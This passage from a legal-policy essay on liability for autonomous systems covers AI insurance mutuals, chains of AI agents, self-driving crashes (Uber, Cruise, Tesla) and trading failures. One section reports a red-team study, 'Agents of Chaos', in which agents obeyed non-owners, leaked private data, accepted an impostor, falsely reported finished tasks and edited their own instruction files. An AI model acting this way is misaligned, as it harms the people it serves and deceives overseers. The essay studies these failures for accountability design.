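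Ten AI developers could copy this by each buying $1 billion of insurance and promising up to $10 billion more after an accident at any of them. Victims could then draw on up to $101 billion, which would roughly cover the AIUC scenario but only 1 per cent of a $10 trillion loss.

A limit on liability reduces care in the same way as a lack of assets. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) propose a mutual insurer, owned by the leading AI companies, that would set standards and have members review each other's incidents. If the insurer had ten members and one caused a $100 billion accident, the developer at fault would contribute about a tenth, and the other nine would lose up to $90 billion between them. Members would therefore have a strong reason to inspect each other's safeguards. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial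 Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on enforcing membership. A government knows where every reactor is and can refuse a licence to an operator that will not contribute. A developer abroad could release a model without joining, and the members could do nothing about its accidents.

Governments can also share the largest losses, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government action to build an AI insurance market. But a public guarantee that was free to developers would move the risk to taxpayers without making anyone more careful, and a government that charged for the guarantee would have to estimate the risk. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*,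 points out that American insurers already have to price hypothetical terrorist attacks and proposes that they do the same for severe AI risks.

Very small losses need a different kind of fund. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). Hardly anyone would go to court over $31, so a developer could cause millions of such losses and pay for almost none of them. A no-fault fund could pay the victims quickly, but it would encourage developers to be careful only if those that caused more losses had to contribute more. That would require knowing whose agent was responsible for each loss.

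### Where proof fails in a chain of agents

Suppose the property-management firm bought its agent from an integrator, a company that builds products from other companies' models. To find the landlord's former tenant, the agent queries a people-search company's agent, which queries a third company's identity-matching agent. The matching agent returns the wrong woman's record with a note that the match is only 60 per cent certain. The firm's agent then reports her to the credit bureau as if the match were certain.

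The woman cannot tell whether the people-search agent dropped the note or the firm's agent ignored it. She may not even know that the other two agents exist, and Srinivasan points out in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that the firm may not know either. No person chose this combination of agents, because the firm's agent picked its helper while it was working.

Suppose she learns who was involved and proves that one company was careless, but it is equally likely to have been the integrator, the people-search company or the matching company. The chance that any particular company was careless is one in three. To win against a company, she must show that it was more than 50 per cent likely to have been careless, so she loses against all three, although one of them certainly harmed her.

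American courts sometimes help in such cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show which hunter had fired it, so California's Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet was not his. But both hunters had been careless, whereas the woman can prove carelessness by only one of three companies, and the other two may have done nothing wrong.

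A record of the messages would show who dropped the note, but she would still have to prove that the note would have made a difference. She could test that by repeating the task only if all three companies had kept the old versions of their systems.

Srinivasan objects that California's ban on blaming the AI leaves unclear which company in a chain loses that defence. This seems mistaken, since the ban applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system. The difficulty is that each company may still blame the others. Srinivasan is more convincing on product liability, whose rules for component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance.

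### Defendants out of reach

A victim may know exactly what happened and still have nobody to sue, because the person responsible can rent a server under a false name, run an agent on it with a downloaded model, and delete everything afterwards.

In *AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) warned the US Senate that victims will go uncompensated if they can sue only hostile users with little money. Arnold would consider making developers strictly liable when criminals misuse stolen or openly released models, but is concerned that covering only stolen models would let developers avoid liability by releasing theirs openly.

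A victim who can identify a foreign developer may still struggle to collect compensation from it. An American court can order the developer to pay, but if the company has no assets in the United States, the victim must ask a court in the developer's own country to enforce the judgment, and that court may refuse.

Contracts can also move liability towards the party least able to pay. Developers of the most desirable models have the bargaining power to make smaller customers promise to reimburse them (an indemnity). Suppose the victims of the $10 million loss recover it all from the developer, which holds an indemnity from the $4 million firm. The developer gets back at most $4 million, so it still has some reason to take care, but less than it would without the indemnity. The firm goes bankrupt over a fault in a model it could not change. Arnold would restrict such indemnities while leaving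 developers free to protect their customers.

### What happened when researchers attacked a group of agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run programs, and put them on chat servers with people and other agents. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on rented virtual machines using OpenClaw, a free framework. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus. Someone injured by one of the Kimi agents would have faced most of the difficulties above at once.

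Shapira and colleagues describe eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information and accepted an impostor as the owner. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, so the problem did not always begin with the agent that did the damage. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when it had not. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

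Shapira and colleagues treat who should be held accountable as an open question for lawyers and policymakers. An owner who gives an agent unrestricted access is an obvious candidate, but so are the stranger who tricked it and the developer whose model could not distinguish the stranger from the owner.

The experiment shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do, since the researchers were trying to cause them. The agents resisted some attacks, for example by refusing to help fake an email. People started most of what the agents did, so a victim would often have found a human instruction in the record.

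### Joint and several liability

Under joint and several liability, each liable party owes the victims the full amount. Suppose a court finds the $4 million firm 70 per cent responsible for the $10 million loss, an integrator 20 per cent and a developer 10 per cent. If each owed only its own share, the firm would owe $7 million but could pay only $4 million, and the victims would receive $7 million. Under joint and several liability they receive the full $10 million, and the integrator and developer cover the $3 million the firm cannot pay.

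Arnold recommends the rule because victims know little about who did what, while the companies can bargain among themselves. The rule would also give a developer a reason to ask whether its customers are insured. But a company with a small share of the fault may have to pay nearly all the damages. Large developers might respond by refusing to let their agents work with small firms' agents, which would leave the market to a few companies.

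The rule also applies only to parties that a court has found liable, so it would not help the woman who cannot show which of three companies was careless. Srinivasan suggests a presumption that would help her: the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. In her case, that developer would be the integrator. This is a sensible starting point, because the coordinating agent chooses the other agents and its developer can make it record what they send back. The presumption is less useful if the coordinating agent is free software written by volunteers.

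### Activity logs and agent identifiers

Srinivasan would require a log entry each time one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Such a log would have shown the woman where the note about the uncertain match disappeared. Engineers have published common formats for recording what agents do, but no law requires companies to use them.

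*Agents of Chaos* suggests that the log must not depend on the agent's own account, because agents reported work they had not done. They could also edit the files that held their operating instructions, so a reliable log would come from the surrounding software and be kept where the agent cannot change it. Storing the log costs money, and it would hold a lot of private information, such as every tenant's name, debts and address. Deleting it sooner protects tenants better but may leave no evidence for a victim who discovers the harm a year later.

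An identifier would connect an agent to the company or person behind it, as a number plate connects a car to its keeper. The identifier needs a form of proof that other systems can check, because the impostor in the experiment showed that a displayed name is not enough. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity a priority in February 2026.

Criminals will not register their agents, but the services that agents use can refuse unregistered ones. If credit bureaus accepted reports only from identified agents, an anonymous operator could not have harmed the woman in this way. This check would also burden people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a journalist whose agent collects public records. Whoever kept the register could see much of what people do. And the check would not stop an agent that attacks a system instead of asking for access.

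A victim can use an identifier to find the defendant, who may still be unable to pay. A credit bureau could also ask for proof of insurance, but this would work only if insurers will sell cover to the firms that need it.

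## Self-driving vehicles

Cars have number plates, and most owners have to insure them, so someone hit by a self-driving car can usually find a defendant with money. Human accountability should therefore work for self-driving cars if it works for any machine that chooses its own actions.

### Who has to watch the road

The standards body SAE International grades automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without waiting for a warning. Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system in 2019. At Level 3, the car monitors the road, and the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no human supervision within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs Level 4 taxis.

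Liability should follow the power to prevent a crash, which moves from the driver to the company as the level rises.

| Arrangement | Who watches the road | Who should usually answer for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The driver | The driver, and also the manufacturer if its design invites inattention |
| Test car with a safety operator | A paid operator | The testing company, including for the operator's carelessness |
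| Car that can ask the driver to take over | The car, until it asks | The manufacturer, until the driver has had a fair chance to take over |
| Driverless taxi | Nobody in the car | The manufacturer and the company running the fleet |

The driver's share of responsibility should probably start to fall before the duty to watch ends. If an assistance system makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles, its driver will stay alert. If the manufacturer improves it to one every 10,000 miles, a typical American driver will go most of a year without correcting it, and many will stop paying attention. Safety researchers call this automation complacency. The driver still has the same legal duty but has become a much worse safeguard, and the manufacturer can predict that.

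### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was driving itself while an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data and cameras.

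According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and never predicted her path correctly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

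About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted a collision that braking could no longer prevent. Uber had designed it to leave hard braking to the operator when braking could only soften the impact. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. It also found that Uber had contributed. The company had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. It had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator. Arizona contributed too, because it let companies test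 without first reviewing their safety plans.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, an Arizona county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

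People often cite this case as an example of the moral crumple zone, but Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing her job. It seems unfair that she alone faced criminal charges, when the company had made her lapse both more likely and more dangerous. Prosecuting Uber was harder because different people had made the decisions about staffing, braking and monitoring, and perhaps none of them was reckless.

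Compensation was simpler. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. It would have had difficulty defending a lawsuit, since it would have been vicariously liable for Vasquez's carelessness. But because the settlement terms were confidential, other companies learned nothing from it about what had gone wrong.

The NTSB could write its report partly because its work is separate from liability. The agency doesn't assign fault, and federal law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The report recommended that companies be required to submit safety assessments to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), before testing on public roads, and that Arizona set up an expert panel to review applications. By then Uber had restored the second operator, begun to monitor operators' attention in real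 time and made the Volvo's emergency braking available during tests.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Its sensors had not detected that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph.

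The human driver who started the accident vanished and was never identified, but SFist (2024) reported that Cruise paid the woman $8 million. Human accountability worked for the victim, because she could find Cruise and Cruise had a rich parent company. Cruise's software was also clearly to blame for the dragging, whoever was to blame for the first impact.

Cruise then failed to give regulators a full account. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes a meeting on 3 October at which the department watched a video that ended when the car first stopped. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The department learned of it from another government agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October.

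The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California reports in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise employees tried to show federal officials at NHTSA a full video that morning, but technical problems cut off the dragging. They supplied a copy later that day. But Cruise's written report and a second report eight days later both left out the dragging. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

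| Authority | Reason for acting | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Unsafe driving and misrepresentation | Immediate suspension of its driverless permits, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Withholding information for 15 days | $112,500 penalty, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Two incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting, September 2024 |
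| Federal prosecutors | Providing a false record | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 |

The three payments total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of what Cruise paid the victim. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates taxis, had the weakest power to fine. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the commission charged the legal maximum of $7,500 for each day of silence, after questioning an offer of $75,000. If that fine had been the only consequence, any company whose fleet earned more than $7,500 a day would have had a financial reason to stay silent as long as possible.

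Losing the permit mattered far more. The DMV suspended it 22 days after the crash, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. GM had other reasons, including competition and cost, but the suspension had left Cruise with no business in its home city.

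Prosecutors charged Cruise over its report of the crash, not over the driving. Nobody at Cruise had meant the car to drag anyone, so prosecutors would have had difficulty finding the mental element of a crime in the crash itself. But people wrote the report, and federal law makes it a crime to falsify a record with intent to influence an investigation. A duty to report can therefore fill part of the gap in criminal law when a machine does the harm, because people can be guilty of reporting falsely. Prosecutors charged only the company, which told them that the employees it held responsible no longer worked there. Cruise can avoid a conviction if it keeps to the agreement.

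### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee had owned his Tesla Model S for about three months when he crashed it near his home in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Autopilot was on, and its cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

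The evidence against McGee was strong. He told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone." The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, and that he knew he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at signs.

But the order lists facts that counted against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but gave McGee no warning. The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on almost anywhere, including the country road where he crashed. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB recommended that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive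 drivers, but Tesla did not respond.

Tesla also had records of how McGee drove. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", which Autopilot imposes on drivers who keep ignoring its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla still gave him no further training and did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

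In August 2025 a Miami jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million of that, with $19.5 million going to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee, whose share was about $86 million, had settled separately. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have collected McGee's share from Tesla as well.

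The split of responsibility roughly follows how much control each party had. Both sides accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. But Tesla had three months of data about a driver who was misusing its product, and years to decide where the product would work. A rule based only on the final seconds would have let Tesla ignore both the data and that decision.

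Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused in February to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which had not ruled by early December 2026.

Business groups support the appeal. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three features the victims thought the car should have had: a block on Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane. The groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers did not expect them. Braking for obstacles outside the lane could also make a car stop for dangers that aren't there, and the car behind might hit it.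 The groups argue that companies will add no safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for not adding three more.

The point about phantom braking is good because an alternative design has to be safer overall. The argument from custom is weaker. General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already tracked the driver's eyes with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. The victims also argued that Autopilot made the driver less careful than he would have been without it, rather than that Tesla had helped him too little, and that it therefore needed safeguards that an ordinary car does not.

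Causation may be Tesla's better argument. The victims' experts accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he could have dropped his phone and crashed in any car. To find Tesla liable, the jury had to believe that he took the risk because he trusted the system. McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times what Tesla owes in compensation. They mainly argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. This limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. Electrek also reports that the trial judge sanctioned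 Tesla in October 2025, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist. Without that data, proving what the car had detected would have been much harder.

### Britain's split between driver and company

In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Parliament decided in advance who would be accountable for a self-driving car. The Act counts a car as driving itself only if no person is controlling it or watching it in order to intervene immediately. Autopilot would not meet that test, so the Act would have treated McGee as an ordinary driver. The Act also creates offences for marketing that could make people think a car drives itself when it does not. NHTSA found the name "Autopilot" misleading in this way because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

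The government must authorise a car before anyone can use it as self-driving. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the car drives safely and legally for as long as it is in use. The entity must show that it is reputable and has enough money to meet this responsibility.

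The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, so they commit no offence if it runs a red light. They must still insure the car, stay fit to drive and take over when the car gives proper notice. A user who ignores that notice loses the immunity once the time allowed for taking over runs out. The Act thus avoids making the user a moral crumple zone, although this protection depends largely on whether the notice gives someone who was reading a book enough time to take over.

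A taxi with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which must monitor its journeys and deal with breakdowns and emergencies. The authorised entity and the operator may be different companies. Under these rules, the entity in the Cruise collision would have been responsible for software that failed to detect a person under the car, and the operator for how its staff responded afterwards.

The Act makes it a crime for either company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The company must also nominate an individual, who can be prosecuted as well unless they took reasonable precautions. This resembles Danaher's idea of managers who accept responsibility in advance, but it is fairer because the crime is misleading the regulator, which the manager can prevent.

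An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't need evidence about the software or proof that anyone was careless. The visitor whose wrist was broken after an AI agent misread a fault report would not have needed either if an authorised car had hit him. Even if the owner had neglected a vital software update, the insurer would have to pay him and could then pursue the owner.

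The victim still has to show that the car caused the accident. Cruise's insurer could have argued that the human driver caused the first impact, but it could hardly have argued that the driver caused the dragging. If the victim was partly at fault, the insurer pays less. A cyclist who was 25 per cent to blame for an injury worth £300,000 in damages would receive £225,000.

The scheme does more to compensate victims than to put pressure on manufacturers. To recover its money, the insurer usually has to prove a defect or negligence, which can be difficult. Suppose one model causes 100 such injuries a year, costing £30 million, and insurers can prove a defect in a quarter of them. The manufacturer pays £7.5 million, and car owners pay the other £22.5 million through their premiums. A £10 million improvement that halved the injuries would prevent £15 million of harm but save the manufacturer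 only £3.75 million. Abraham and Rabin's proposal would avoid this by making the manufacturer pay from the start. Britain relies instead on the regulator, which can order the improvement or withdraw the authorisation.

No British court has tested the arrangement. In 2025 the government said it expected the full scheme to take effect in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026.

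### Traffic tickets without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because the state's rules for moving violations were written for vehicles with a driver. Parking tickets did not raise this problem because they go to the vehicle's owner, and San Francisco gave Waymo 589 of them in 2024.

Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, so it looks weaker than a human driver's ticket. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the driving system as the driver, so police can ticket the company. In Britain, the regulator can impose a penalty on the authorised entity when one of its cars does something that would be an offence for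 a human driver.

However, a fine the size of an ordinary ticket would hardly trouble a company with thousands of cars. The notices are more useful as information. A hundred notices for the same illegal turn probably mean one fault in the software, which the manufacturer can correct in every car at once. If it does not, the DMV can suspend its permit, as it did with Cruise, when the fleet's performance shows that the cars are unsafe. Whether notices prevent accidents will depend on how readily the DMV suspends permits for violations in which nobody gets hurt.

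### How safe driverless cars have been

Waymo has by far the longest record of operating without a human driver, and its own staff have produced or helped produce most of the analysis. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study done with the insurer Swiss Re, counts liability claims. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares Waymo's crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo has since extended that comparison on its website.

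| Evidence | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lillo and colleagues, insurance claims | 25.3 million | Privately insured human drivers in the same areas | 9 property damage claims instead of an expected 78, and 2 injury claims instead of 26 |
| Kusano and colleagues, crashes | 56.7 million | Estimated human crash rates on similar roads | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians |
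| Waymo's website, crashes to June 2025 | 96 million | Estimated human crash rates on similar roads | 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 80% fewer with any injury |

It would be hard to explain away all of these large differences. Claims and crash reports have different weaknesses but lead to the same conclusion. Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, which have modern safety equipment, and still found that Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

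The comparisons require judgement. People fail to report many minor crashes, while Waymo must report nearly all of its own, so researchers have to estimate how many crashes human drivers leave unreported. Waymo also decides where and in what weather its cars drive. Both injury claims against Waymo were still open when Di Lillo and colleagues wrote, so the final count could have been lower.

Deaths are too rare for these distances to settle much. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was safer than people. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, the chance that an equally dangerous fleet would drive n miles without one is about

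e^(−r × n)

For that chance to fall to 5 per cent, r × n must be about 3. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so n is about 275 million miles, nearly three times the distance in the last row of the table. A single death would increase the distance required.

Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies' cars. In September 2023, Cruise reported that its cars had 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. That may well have been true, but the cars could also fail to detect a person underneath them, a flaw the collision figure did not reveal.

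### What made the cars safer

None of this evidence isolates the effect of liability. Waymo faces lawsuits, permit conditions and crash reporting at once, and it would lose customers if its cars were known to be dangerous. Still, the three cases show which mechanisms led to visible changes, and how fast.

California took 22 days to get Cruise's driverless cars off its roads. The Benavides jury gave its verdict more than six years after the crash, and Tesla has not exhausted its appeals. A company can sell millions of cars in six years. The prospect of a verdict may have influenced Tesla earlier, but Tesla did not restrict McGee after his car repeatedly locked him out of Autopilot, so the influence was evidently too weak in his case.

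Recalls have a wider effect than damages. Cruise's settlement compensated one woman, while its recall changed the software in all 950 cars. But a recall's effect depends on the remedy. After NHTSA found that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software, but did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and noted 20 crashes in cars that had received the update.

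Mandatory crash reporting supports the other ways of holding companies accountable. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or Level 2 assistance. At the time of the Cruise collision, companies had to report a serious crash within a day; in 2025, NHTSA extended that deadline to five days. Outsiders can check Waymo's comparisons against these reports instead of relying on Waymo's word. The reports also make it harder for a company to mislead one regulator, because another may have a fuller account. The DMV found out about the dragging because another regulator had such an account.

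Liability did things that regulators did not. It compensated the victims, and in *Benavides* it forced the disclosure of a record of what the car had detected. It could also hold Tesla to a higher standard than federal rules, none of which required a camera to watch the driver. This matters when regulators are slow or, as in Arizona in 2018, barely involved. But liability alone would have left Cruise's cars on the road while lawyers negotiated, and it can do little until someone gets hurt.

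In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times that Waymo taxis had illegally passed its school buses stopped for children. No child was hurt, so no family had an injury to sue over. NHTSA was already investigating, and Waymo recalled the software that December.

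## Algorithmic trading

Financial firms let machines make decisions long before carmakers did, and the machines act too fast for a safety operator to supervise. After a trader decides to sell 75,000 futures contracts, for example, an algorithm chooses the price, size and timing of each order, picks an exchange and decides when to cancel. In 2012 one such program at the American broker Knight Capital made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. A person who took two seconds to approve each trade would have needed 93 days without a break. People can set limits beforehand, watch the totals and stop the program, but they cannot approve each order.

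Most of the programs behind past crashes and court cases followed fixed rules that a person wrote. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) distinguishes these from programs that use reinforcement learning, which develop their own strategies by trying out trades and recording the results. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and large hedge funds are adopting AI for trading. If a fixed rule does harm, an investigator can ask who chose it and why, but nobody chose the rule that a learning program develops.

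### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's program followed fixed rules to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed trades, so Power Peg would no longer stop once it had filled an order. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change. In July 2012 Knight updated the program for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange, and the update reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

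A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, the missed server responded to the signal by running Power Peg, which kept sending orders for trades that were already complete, so 212 customer orders produced the 4 million trades.

Knight's staff could have caught the mistake. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

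Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm would pay a $12 million penalty.

Knight was easy to hold accountable because investigators had one firm to examine, complete records, and a program that had done exactly what its code specified. The SEC avoided making the technician a moral crumple zone by basing its case on the firm's missing checks.

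### Whether the loss deterred more than the fine

Knight's loss was 38 times its $12 million fine. The firm needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year. Any trading firm would fear those consequences more than the fine.

But Knight already faced the risk of ruin before 1 August, and it still did not have a second technician check the work. Suppose that check would have cost $100,000 a year. It would have been worth buying if it cut the yearly chance of a $460 million loss by at least 1 in 4,600. Adding the fine lowers that threshold only to 1 in 4,720, so it adds little to Knight's already ample financial reason to check.

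Knight had made an earlier mistake in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The economic argument for liability assumes that a firm weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk. Knight never considered whether its other systems needed a precaution, and a larger fine would probably not have changed that.

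Trading should be a favourable case for deterrence, because a firm loses money on its own bad trades without anyone suing it. Much of Knight's loss went to the traders on the other side. The property-management firm loses nothing when its agent reports the wrong woman unless she makes a successful claim. Since the risk of ruin did not make Knight check its servers, the more distant risk of a lawsuit is unlikely to be a stronger deterrent.

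Regulation did not prevent the failure either, even though the SEC's market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year. However, the SEC's order showed other firms what the rule required. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's summary for brokers, lists, among other measures, controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

### The crash of May 2010

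Sometimes no single firm's mistake explains the harm. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that on 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, then quickly recovered most of the loss and closed down 348. According to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted by TraderPlanet, a mutual fund group had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to account for 9 per cent of trading volume, regardless of price.

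That rule was dangerous when combined with other firms' programs. The program would aim to sell about 9,000 contracts if the market traded 100,000 in a minute, and about 18,000 if it traded 200,000. High-speed traders bought many of its contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster even though hardly anyone new wanted to buy. Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints the joint report's conclusion that interaction between such programs "can quickly erode liquidity", meaning that traders can no longer find buyers or sellers at reasonable prices.

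The trouble spread to individual shares. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 per cent away from the securities' value moments before, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which undid much of the harm without anyone having to prove fault.

The CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, concluded that there was "no one culprit". According to CNNMoney (2010), Waddell & Reed, named in news reports as the seller, said it had not intended to disrupt the market and was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day. American prosecutors later accused the British trader Navinder Sarao of causing the crash with a program that placed deceptive orders (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017). In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and placing deceptive orders. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but they do not explain why the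 selling program sped up as others resold its contracts.

A negligence claim against the seller might succeed, since a program that ignores price is an obvious risk in a volatile market. But an investor who sold a share for a penny would also have to prove that selling futures could foreseeably make that share fall. Each high-speed trader could argue that its program was harmless alone. As with a chain of AI agents, people can understand what happened and still not know who should pay for the losses.

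A market-wide rule worked better that day. The Chicago exchange's systems automatically paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. Such a pause works regardless of whose program is responsible, and American exchanges later introduced similar limits for individual shares.

### What the programmer knew in *Quoine v B2C2*

Two programs can also make a contract that no person would have accepted. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, where its own program supplied most of the buy and sell offers. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update this program, which could then no longer read prices on other exchanges. Offers on the exchange began to run out. On 19 April, the exchange's system calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, so it bought ether for them at the best available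 price.

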